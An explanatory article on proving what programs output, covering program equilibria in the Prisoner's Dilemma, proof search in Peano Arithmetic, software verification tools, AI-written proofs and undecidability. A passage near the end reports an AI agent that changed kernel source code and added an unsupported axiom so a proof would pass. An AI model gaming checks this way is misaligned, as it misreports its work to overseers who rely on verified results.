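# Proving what a program will output, and agents that decide by such proofs

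## Programs that read and reason about other programs

A computer program is a piece of text that other programs, such as compilers and virus scanners, routinely take as input. It is harder to prove from the text alone what a program will return when it runs. Logicians and computer scientists have long studied this problem, and engineers use the resulting methods to check software. A smaller literature in game theory and decision theory covers the case where the analysed program is itself choosing an action and may be analysing its analyser at the same time. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the study of such encounters open-source game theory.

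Source code is the text a programmer writes to specify how a program will behave. The same text can serve as instructions to carry out and as data to read and compare, a double role that Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces to the mathematician John von Neumann. A program's input is the data it receives, and its output is what it returns when it halts. An output claim is a statement of the form "program p, run on input x, returns y". If p doubles numbers, the output claim is true for x = 4 and y = 8 but false for x = 4 and y = 9. The input x may be the source code of a program, even of p.

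### Running, simulating, proving

Running p on x settles a claim about its output if p halts, but only after p has acted, which is too late for anyone who has to respond beforehand. If p loops forever, running it never gives an answer. No general method can tell in advance which programs will halt (the halting problem).

A program q can simulate another program p by carrying out p's steps one at a time on an internal copy of p's memory. It then reads off the result and acts. If p loops forever, q never acts. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that if p also decides what to do by simulating q, the two programs fall into an infinite regress and compute indefinitely. He considered having a program simulate only N steps of its opponent and take a default action if the opponent has not halted by then. This produces a hierarchy in which a program with a larger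 N can forecast more opponents, with no program at the top.

A proof derives the claim about p's output from p's source by logic. For example, if a program ignores its input and returns the letter D, reading its code is enough to prove that it returns D on every input, while a run covers only one input. Another program might start from 0, add 2 a billion times, and report whether the total is even. Running it takes a billion additions, but proving its output takes only a few lines, because adding 2 to an even number always gives an even number.

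In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note that simulation and proof are closely related, because a completed simulation is a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. But a proof need not retrace the program's run, so when two programs analyse each other, a short proof may exist even though mutual simulation would never end.

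### Proof systems and proof search

A proof system consists of fixed axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A machine can therefore check whether any finite list of formulas is a proof.

The default system in this literature is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A handful of its axioms govern zero, the successor operation (written x′, the number after x), addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction:

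φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x)

If 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each formula φ, so it has infinitely many, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. A program can rely on a sound system's proof that p returns y on x, because p must then return y on x. If the system proves even one false claim about an output, a program that relies on it could be wrong about its opponent even though the proof is formally valid.

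A proof search looks for such proofs automatically. In the version of Critch and colleagues, it goes through all strings in alphabetical order up to a maximum length k, called the proof budget, and passes each to a proof checker. It returns True if it finds a valid proof of the target statement, and False if the strings run out. The search always halts because only finitely many strings fit within the budget, but it rarely halts soon. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and a budget of 100, there are more than 10¹³⁰ candidates. Practical verification tools use heuristics to guide the search. Theoretical work mostly ignores running time and focuses on which proofs exist within the budget.

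A proof search can fail even on an obviously true claim if the limit on proof length is too low. The program above obviously returns D, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so a search with k = 10 returns False. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, would be ample in any reasonable proof language.

### Programs and proofs as numbers

PA has symbols for numbers and operations on numbers, and none for programs. Kurt Gödel's method of coding bridges the gap by assigning a number to every text. In the scheme of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol first gets a number of its own: "0" gets 1, the successor mark ′ gets 2, "=" gets 5, and so on. The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into a single number, one uses its entries as exponents of successive primes:

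2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430

The coding is reversible because every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it codes the sequence 1, 2, which stands for the expression 0′, the numeral for one. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too.

Checking a proof is a mechanical procedure, and PA can express every mechanically decidable relation between numbers. So there is an arithmetical formula Prf(m, n) that holds exactly when m codes a proof of the formula with code n. The sentence □φ, defined using Prf, is the arithmetical sentence "there is a number m that codes a proof of φ", and □ₖφ adds the condition that the proof has at most k symbols.

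Claims about a program's output can also be written as sentences of arithmetic. The source code of a program p is a string, so it has a number. A run that halts is a finite list of machine states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule, so it has a number too. The claim "p on x returns y" becomes the sentence "there is a number that codes a run of p on x ending in y". This works for any programming language, because PA can represent any computable function. If the claim is true, PA proves it, since the number coding the actual run is an example and checking it takes only finite arithmetic. If p never halts on x, the claim is false, but PA may not be able to prove that.

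It is easy to confuse □φ with the statement that PA proves φ. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts the difference, "PA proves φ" is an assertion that people make about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can occur as a line within a PA proof. This is how PA can be used to reason about a program that itself searches for PA proofs. Budgets bring a further trap, and Duclaux and colleagues separate three situations:

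- φ has no proof of at most k symbols;
- the negation ¬φ has a proof of at most k symbols;
- the system proves ¬□ₖφ, the sentence that no proof of φ fits within the budget.

In a sound system, a proof of ¬φ guarantees that every search for a proof of φ fails, and a proof of ¬□ₖφ guarantees that the search with budget k fails. A failed search does not prove ¬φ. The system can always prove that a search with budget k failed, for instance by checking every candidate string, but that proof may be far longer than k.

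### Programs that refer to themselves

To predict how an opponent will respond to it, a program has to work with its own source code. The standard technique for this is quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It avoids pasting the program's whole text into itself, which would fail because the pasted copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

Howard gives a plain-English example of an algorithm that recognises copies of itself. It consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that a candidate text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. The quoted passage doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, because the algorithm uses it twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation. Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines, made up of 18 instructions, 18 lines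 of data that repeat them, and an END.

The trick is fully general. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can have access to its own source, and the diagonal lemma does the corresponding job in arithmetic. For any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence S for which PA proves

S ↔ A(code of S)

A definition such as "cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program" is legitimate, although it looks circular.

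### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). With Howard's payoffs, player 1's listed first, the game is:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Outcomes are written in the same order, so (C, D) means that player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. This makes (D, D) the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing only their own action. Yet both players prefer (C, C) to (D, D). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the puzzle is commonly read as a conflict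 between individual and group rationality. Tennenholtz gives a computing example in which two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, and each would most like to use the other's space while withholding their own.

In the program game built on this dilemma, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players receive the payoffs in the table. Every program must halt. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops, and Howard uses a time limit. Two simple entries are CooperateBot, which always returns C, and DefectBot, which always returns D.

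A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects. But the argument that defection is always better is not conclusive in the program game, because it holds the opponent's action fixed, and changing one's program can change what the opponent's program returns.

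### CliqueBot

The simplest program to exploit this has the following form, where my_source stands for the program's own text, obtained by quining:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Two identical copies of CliqueBot both return C, so each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot returns D, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with outcome (C, C). CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

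Howard imagined a tournament of five such programs and five DefectBots in which each program plays every other program once. Each DefectBot earns 9 points. Each self-recognising program earns 13, because it gets 2 points instead of 1 in each game against its four copies.

Several people arrived at this program independently. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of players who can inspect one another's code, although Binmore regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. As Howard's paper went to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had obtained the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. Tennenholtz also extended the construction to arbitrary games, where programs that compare texts and punish any mismatch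 can sustain every feasible payoff combination that gives each player at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares source text. Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot with an added comment, such as "# final version", which the computer skips. The program still follows the same rule, cooperating only with an exact copy of itself, but the two source files are no longer identical, so both programs return D and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Howard had already observed that a few extra spaces are enough to split a population into groups that cooperate only among themselves. Translating the program into another programming language has the same effect.

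These fixes help only a little. Howard suggested comparing just the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs with nothing else in common could recognise each other, but a comment inside the subroutine would break this comparison too. A programmer could instead supply a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone, rather than the program, must then do all the reasoning about who belongs on the list before the game starts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle, and favour programs that treat any two opponents alike if they act alike.

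An output claim concerns what an opponent does, regardless of how its source code is written. Two opponents with different source code can both return C on the same input, so a program can act on that fact without comparing their code. FairBot, named by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent returns C when run on FairBot's source code. It is not obvious whether such a proof exists when the opponent is also searching for a proof about FairBot. The ten cases below are ordered from least to most entanglement between the analysing program and the one it analyses, starting with a small program that ignores its analyser.

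## One small program checked by several verification methods

The first program adds the integers from 1 to n, then returns C if the total is even and D if it is odd. It never reads its opponent's source code, so the analysing program cannot affect its output.

```
def sum_parity(n):
    total = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        total = total + i
        i = i + 1
    if total % 2 == 0:
        return C
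    else:
        return D
```

For n = 10 the total goes through 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, 45 and 55. Since 55 is odd, the program returns D. Like any completed run, this list of values is also a proof of the output claim.

For n = 10¹², a computer that completes a billion rounds of the loop per second needs about 17 minutes. A proof that wrote out the whole run would have a trillion lines, far more than the billion characters that Critch and colleagues considered ample for a proof search. But a proof of a few lines also exists and would easily fit.

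### Hoare logic

Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969, is a set of rules for proving facts about programs piece by piece. Its statements have the form

{P} S {Q}

and mean that if condition P holds before the code S runs, and S halts, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Together they specify what S should do. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes the element at position k from a list. The precondition is that the list has a position k. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, that everything before position k is unchanged, and that everything after it has moved up one place. For the summing program, P could be n = 10¹² and Q could be "the result is C".

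Each kind of instruction has its own rule. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition:

{Q with e in place of x} x = e {Q}

For example, i ≤ 5 holds after the instruction i = i + 1 only if i + 1 ≤ 5 holds before it.

Loops are harder, because the same code runs many times with different values. The rule for loops uses an invariant I, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop:

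if {I and b} S {I}, then {I} while b: S {I and not b}

Here b is the loop's test and S is its body. If one round preserves I, then any number of rounds does. When the loop ends, I still holds and b is false.

For the summing program, a suitable invariant is

total = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n + 1

When the program is about to add 4, for instance, the total is 4 × 3/2 = 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. The proof goes as follows:

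1. At the start, total is 0 and i is 1. The invariant holds because 1 × 0/2 = 0 and n is not negative.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and i ≤ n. Adding i to i(i − 1)/2 gives i(i + 1)/2. The program then increases i by one, and in terms of the new i this total is again i(i − 1)/2. The old i was at most n, so the new one is at most n + 1.
3. When the loop ends, i ≤ n is false but i ≤ n + 1 is true. So i = n + 1, and the total is n(n + 1)/2.

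For n = 10¹² the total is 5 × 10¹¹ × (10¹² + 1). The first factor is even, so the total is even and the program returns C. The same proof shows that for any input n, the total is even exactly when n or n + 1 is a multiple of 4, so the program returns D for n = 10.

So far the proof shows only that the program returns C if it halts. A program that loops forever satisfies every Hoare triple, because a triple only covers runs that end. To prove that the program outputs C, we must also prove that it halts. The quantity n + 1 − i falls by one in each round and cannot go below 0, so the loop must end.

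In languages such as Dafny and Verus, programmers write the preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code. The verifier applies the rules to produce logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an automatic solver. The invariant is usually the difficult part. If the programmer writes "total ≥ 0" instead of the formula above, every round preserves this invariant, but it doesn't determine whether the total is even. The verifier then reports a failure even though the program is correct.

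### Unrolling the loop for a solver

The solvers behind these tools are SMT solvers, short for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a formula and looks for values of its variables that make the formula true. Johnson, in *Formal Verification with SMT Solvers*, describes the usual design, which combines a search over true and false with a second solver that understands a particular subject, such as arithmetic. Take the formula

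(total = 55 or total = 57) and total is even

The search replaces the three statements with letters, giving the formula (A or B) and E, and first tries making A and E true. The arithmetic solver rejects this because 55 is odd, and the search records that A and E can't both be true. The search then tries B and E, which fails the same way. No options remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

To verify a program, a tool gives the solver a formula that describes a violation. Any values that satisfy the formula describe a run in which the program goes wrong. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such run exists. Johnson warns that these solvers are weak on non-linear arithmetic, where variables are multiplied together. The summing program's invariant contains i × i, but the squares cancel when the solver compares the two sides, so this case is easy.

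Bounded model checking does without invariants. It copies out the loop body a fixed number of times and turns the copies into one formula. For n = 10 the formula is

total₁ = 1, total₂ = total₁ + 2, …, total₁₀ = total₉ + 10, total₁₀ is even

This is unsatisfiable, so the program cannot return C for n = 10 and must return D. For n = 10¹², the formula would need a trillion copies of the loop body. A tool that stops after ten copies gives no information about the output, because the loop has not finished by then.

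Symbolic execution is similar, but it follows one path through the program at a time, with a symbol N in place of the input. It records the condition N must meet for the program to take each path. For the program to leave the loop after exactly three rounds, N must be at least 3 and less than 4, so N = 3 and the program returns C. Here each path of one or more rounds covers a single input, so symbolic execution is no better than running the program. The method is much more useful when a program has many branches and few long loops, because one path can then cover millions of inputs.

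Unrolling is good at finding bugs that tests miss. *Lecture 19* (Vadhan, 2021) applies it to binary search, which looks up a value k in a sorted list A. The program keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the position of k. In each round it compares k with the entry at the midpoint m = (ℓ + u)/2 and discards the half of the range that cannot contain k. Vadhan adds a check at the end of each round that 0 ≤ ℓ ≤ u, and translates two rounds of the loop into 30 constraints, the last of which requires the check to fail.

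The constraints have no solution if the variables range over all natural numbers, but the solver finds one if they are 32-bit words, which wrap round to 0 after 2³² − 1. For example, if ℓ = 2³¹ and u = 2³¹ + 2, their sum is 2³² + 2, which wraps round to 2, so the program computes m = 1 instead of 2³¹ + 1. If A[1] is greater than k, the program sets u to 1, far below ℓ. There are roughly 2⁶⁴ pairs of bounds to test, and the bug appears only with lists of more than two billion entries. Computing the midpoint as ℓ + (u − ℓ)/2 avoids the problem.

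### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. A simple version records only whether each number is even, odd or unknown. It uses rules such as "even plus odd is odd".

In the summing program, total starts even and i starts odd. After one round, total is odd and i is even. The analysis needs a single description that fits every visit to the top of the loop, so it merges the two cases and records both variables as unknown. Another round changes nothing, so the analysis stops. It takes the same small amount of work for n = 10 and n = 10¹², and returns "unknown" both times.

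The same analysis succeeds on the earlier program that adds 2 a billion times, because its total is even at every visit to the top of the loop.

A finer analysis can also handle the summing program. Suppose it records the remainder of i on division by 4 together with the parity of the total:

| Remainder of i at the top of the loop | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 | even |
| 2 | odd |
| 3 | odd |
| 0 | even |

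Each round of the loop moves the program down one row, or from the last row back to the first. For n = 10¹² the loop ends with i = 10¹² + 1, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the total is even and the program returns C. But someone has to think of tracking remainders by 4, and the analysis must also include the fact that i equals n + 1 when the loop ends.

### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) and Isabelle are programs for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user defines the objects, states a theorem and gives the main steps of a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The library of game-playing programs in a later case is also written in Lean.

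To deal with the summing program, a user could define a function S by

S(0) = 0 and S(n + 1) = S(n) + (n + 1)

and prove 2 × S(n) = n(n + 1) by induction. The formula holds for 0. If it holds for n, then 2 × S(n + 1) = n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), so it holds for n + 1. This is the induction axiom of PA at work, and the algebra is the same as in step 2 of the invariant proof. The user types one command to start the induction and another to do the algebra, and the assistant fills in the details. The user must also prove that the loop really computes S(n), which requires a formal description of the programming language.

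Writing a proof in a proof assistant is more work than adding invariants to a Dafny program, but it makes failures easier to understand. Ye and colleagues point out that SMT solvers behave as black boxes, so proofs that rely on them can be brittle and hard to debug. A proof assistant shows the intermediate steps, so a person or an AI model can see which one failed.

The methods compare as follows:

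| Method | What is automatic | What a person or an AI must supply | What "don't know" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic with an SMT solver | Producing the verification conditions and proving most of them | The specification and the loop invariants | The program is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the solver gave up |
| Bounded model checking and symbolic execution | Building and solving the formulas | The property to check and a limit on the number of rounds | There may be a violation in a longer run, or on a path the tool did not reach |
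| Abstract interpretation | The whole analysis | The choice of what to track, which is often built into the tool | The tracked information does not settle the question |
| Proof assistant | Checking every step and filling in routine ones | The specification and the main steps of the proof | Nobody has found a proof yet |

Better tools can make "don't know" rarer, but no method gives a correct answer for every program, as the next case explains.

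### Verified operating systems

The best-known sizeable verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The original proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines of Isabelle long. The group estimates that the whole project, including design, new research and new tools, took about 25 person-years.

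AI has since made such proofs much cheaper. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Their Rocq development has about 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated about a fifth and AI agents wrote the rest. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of servers.

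The proof applies to the compiled machine code, running on a model of a computer with eight processor cores, interrupts and power failures. One result is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond on the screen only with `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. As with a Hoare triple, this does not guarantee that the system responds at all, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran the system to check that it does.

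The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its accompanying programs. In one, the kernel failed to clear the processor's instruction cache after loading a new program, so the processor could execute instructions left over from an old one.

People still had to design the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents were good at proving clearly stated claims but poor at choosing the concepts to state them in. For example, the agents first described every file operation by the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications too long and fragile to work with. They could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them define files, directories and the file system as objects in their own right.

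### Proofs written by AI models

AI models have improved quickly on benchmarks of this work. The VERINA benchmark of Ye and colleagues tests whether a model can write the code, specification and proof for 189 small programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best general model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%. A model trained to prove theorems reached 11.2%. Repeated corrections using Lean's error messages raised the success rate to at most 20.1%.

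By October 2026, a system called EasyProver had resolved all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, meaning that it proved each statement either true or false. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built around Anthropic's model Fable 5 with no additional training. An agent working on a theorem can hand parts of it to other agents, each of which starts with an empty context and returns only what it has proved or learned.

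Ganguly and colleagues also tested it on *AlgoVeri* (2026), which covers classical algorithms; CLEVER, a set of short programming exercises; and NTP4VC, a set of verification conditions from industrial software. These benchmarks had become too easy, so the team created a harder one, AEGIS.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Earlier result | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 4.9% (o3, one attempt) | 100% |
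| AlgoVeri | 77 | 5.2% to 18.2% (general models, 128 attempts) | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 0% to 1.7% (general models, 8 attempts) | 99.5% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 11.2% to 23.6% (general models, 128 attempts) | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that worked in its version of Lean |
| AEGIS | 2,000 | none | 52.7% |

The earlier results count only proofs, while EasyProver's results on the first four benchmarks also count refutations. On NTP4VC, for example, EasyProver found 588 proofs and 9 refutations. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without the system of agents, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the system and how much from the model.

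The AEGIS tasks concern Rust programs that a tool has translated into Lean. They are harder partly because the translation keeps details of real machines, such as the limited size of integers. For example, the summing program's total for n = 10¹² is about 5 × 10²³, but an unsigned 64-bit integer can hold only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The Lean translation treats an overflow as a failure, so the program would fail after about six billion rounds and never return C. To prove anything about its output, one would first need a precondition that keeps n small enough.

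EasyProver had 30 minutes for each AEGIS statement. It proved 66.7% of the statements about easy programming problems and 37.6% of those about hard ones. It left 943 of the 2,000 statements unresolved, each of which could be true or false.

### What stays trusted

A verified program can still go wrong if the specification is wrong, if the model of the language or machine is wrong, or if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof.

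The most common problem is the specification. For the summing program, a verifier will easily prove the postcondition "the result is C or D". The proof is valid for every n, but an opponent can't use it to determine which of the two the program will output.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in AI-written code. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using a published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on one benchmark, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. The published prompt had no instruction to write one, so the mistake was to treat Dafny's acceptance as a measure of correctness.

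Requiring a postcondition helps, but a wrong program can still satisfy a weak one. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, where the postcondition only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Their own system required every program to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, but 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs on two benchmarks still failed hidden tests.

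Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much a good specification is worth. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python software and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix them:

- Without a specification, its fixes passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the correct ones, and the success rate fell to 58.2%.
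- With a correct formal specification, its fixes passed the tests for 95.1% of the issues on average. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%.
- When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. Most of the failures described some of the required behaviour correctly and left out the rest.

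A false assumption can also go unnoticed in a specification. At one stage of the xv6 project, the theorem that the file system would survive a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

The model of the language or machine matters because the same program text can behave differently on different systems. The proof that the summing program returns C for n = 10¹² assumes integers of unlimited size, as in Python. In C with unsigned 64-bit integers, the total wraps round to the wrong value. The program still returns C, because wrapping subtracts a multiple of 2⁶⁴, which doesn't change whether the total is odd or even. In the Lean translation of the Rust version, the program fails.

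The first seL4 proof covered the C code. *seL4* states that the proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later added a proof that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code. Another option is to verify the compiler. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes researchers who spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, a verified C compiler, with random programs. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which they found no case of wrong code.

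The xv6 proof starts from the machine code, so it depends on a model of the processor but not on the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model while trying to complete a proof. They also compared their model of the whole computer with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies, including errors in their model that they then fixed.

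The proof assistant's kernel checks the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, so nobody needs to read them. To understand the theorem about the screen output, a reader needs 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model. The reader must also know which axioms the proof uses.

This last point caused trouble in the xv6 project, where one agent could not prove a claim about creating files because the kernel contained a bug. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and on another it added a new axiom. The researchers caught the axiom because their system automatically listed every axiom the main theorem depended on. Ganguly and colleagues guard against similar tricks by preventing the agents from editing the theorem and accepting only axioms from a fixed list. Without such a list, an agent could add a false axiom and use it to prove a false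 output claim, and every step would still pass the checker.

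## A program that does the opposite of what is proved about it

The summing program runs the same way whether or not anyone analyses it. But a program can also analyse itself and then do the opposite of whatever the analysis concludes. Such a program has no practical use, but it shows where every method of proving outputs must fail.

### The halting problem

Suppose there were a procedure `returns(p, x, y)` that could decide every output claim. It would always halt, giving True if p returns y on x, and False if p returns something else or never halts. Then anyone could write the following program:

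```
def Contrary(p):
    if returns(p, p, C):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Contrary takes the source code of a program p and uses `returns` to check whether p returns C when run on its own source. If the result is True, Contrary returns D, and if it is False, Contrary returns C. So when Contrary is run on its own source, `returns` gives the wrong result either way. The same argument applies to any procedure used as `returns`, so no procedure can correctly decide every claim about what a program outputs.

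The halting problem is to decide whether p halts on x. A procedure that solved it would also decide output claims. If the procedure showed that p halts on x, one could run p and compare the result with y, and if it showed that p never halts, the claim that p returns y would be false. Since no procedure decides every output claim, none solves the halting problem. This is how Vadhan proves the theorem.

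Strachey (1965) published an even shorter proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. His program tests whether it will halt, loops forever if the result is yes, and stops if it is no. Alan Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details and had never seen one in print.

Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that Turing never mentions halting in that paper and designed his machines to run forever. He did prove that no procedure can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability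 of the Halting Problem*, guided a theorem prover to find a proof of the theorem for programs in a version of Lisp.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program returns on each input, and not on how its text is written. For example, "returns C on every input" is semantic, but "contains a while loop" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

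The proof turns any such procedure into a solution to the halting problem. Take the property "returns C on every input". To find out whether a program a halts on input i, write:

```
def Test(opponent_source):
    run a on i
    return C
```

If a halts on i, Test returns C on every input. If a never halts on i, Test never returns anything. So a procedure that could recognise programs that always return C would reveal whether a halts on i. For another property, replace the last line with the code of a program that has it. (This assumes that programs that never halt lack the property. If they have it, apply the argument to its opposite.)

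Being unexploitable is not a semantic property in Rice's sense, because it also depends on how opponents react to a program's text. For example, suppose we add a comment to CliqueBot's text but the new program still cooperates only with the original CliqueBot. The two programs return the same output on every input, but only the new one is exploitable, because it cooperates with CliqueBot, which defects against it because their texts differ. Still, no procedure can decide which programs are unexploitable, since it could be used to decide whether any program a halts on any input i. If a halts on i, Test cooperates with DefectBot and is exploitable. Otherwise, Test never cooperates with anyone, so it is unexploitable.

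### What a patient search can find

Since PA proves every true output claim, a search through all strings in order of length, with no budget limit, will eventually settle whether p returns y on x, as long as p halts on x. The search will find either a proof that p returns y or a proof that it returns something else, whichever is true.

PA can prove that many programs never halt, such as a loop that keeps returning to the same state, but if PA is sound, it cannot prove this for every program that never halts. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by searching simultaneously for a proof that p halts on x and a proof that it does not, because one of the two would always turn up. Adding axioms settles some of these cases but never all of them, because the same argument applies to any sound system whose proofs a machine can check.

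Another contrary program gives an explicit example:

```
def G():
    for s in all_strings_in_order:
        if s is a PA proof of "G never halts":
            return C
```

Suppose PA proved that G never halts. Then G would eventually find the proof and halt. Whenever a program halts, PA can prove that it does, so PA would also prove that G halts. PA would then be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a statement and its negation. So if PA is consistent, G never halts, and PA cannot prove this.

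This matters for an agent that waits for a proof that its opponent cooperates. If a proof exists, the agent will eventually find it. If none exists, the agent may wait forever, because it may never learn that there is no proof to find. A proof budget solves this problem but creates another.

### AntiBot

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show what goes wrong. It searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it plays D, and plays C if it finds one:

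```
def AntiBot(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot returns D on AntiBot's source"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let φ be the statement in quotation marks. If the proof system is sound, AntiBot's behaviour follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the search finds a proof of φ. Then AntiBot returns C. But φ is true, because the system is sound, so AntiBot returns D. It can't return both, so φ has no proof of at most k symbols.
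2. The search is finite, so it ends and returns False.
3. AntiBot therefore returns D, which makes φ true.
4. AntiBot halts, so φ has a proof. By step 1, this proof has more than k symbols.

One such proof is a written record of AntiBot's whole run, including the check of every string of up to k symbols. Shorter proofs may exist, but they all have more than k symbols.

The four steps above are not a short PA proof of φ, because step 1 assumes that PA is sound, and PA has no such axiom.

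AntiBot's own search does not find a proof of φ, but another program with a large enough budget can find one and correctly predict that AntiBot returns D. One can then write a new AntiBot with that larger budget, which the other program cannot predict. Howard similarly found that no simulating program could predict all the others.

AntiBot's search for a proof of φ fails although φ is true, so a failed search does not disprove φ. It is also not always possible to prove within budget k that a search with budget k failed. If it were, the failure of AntiBot's search would give a proof within k that AntiBot returns D. That would be a proof of φ, so the search would have found it instead of failing.

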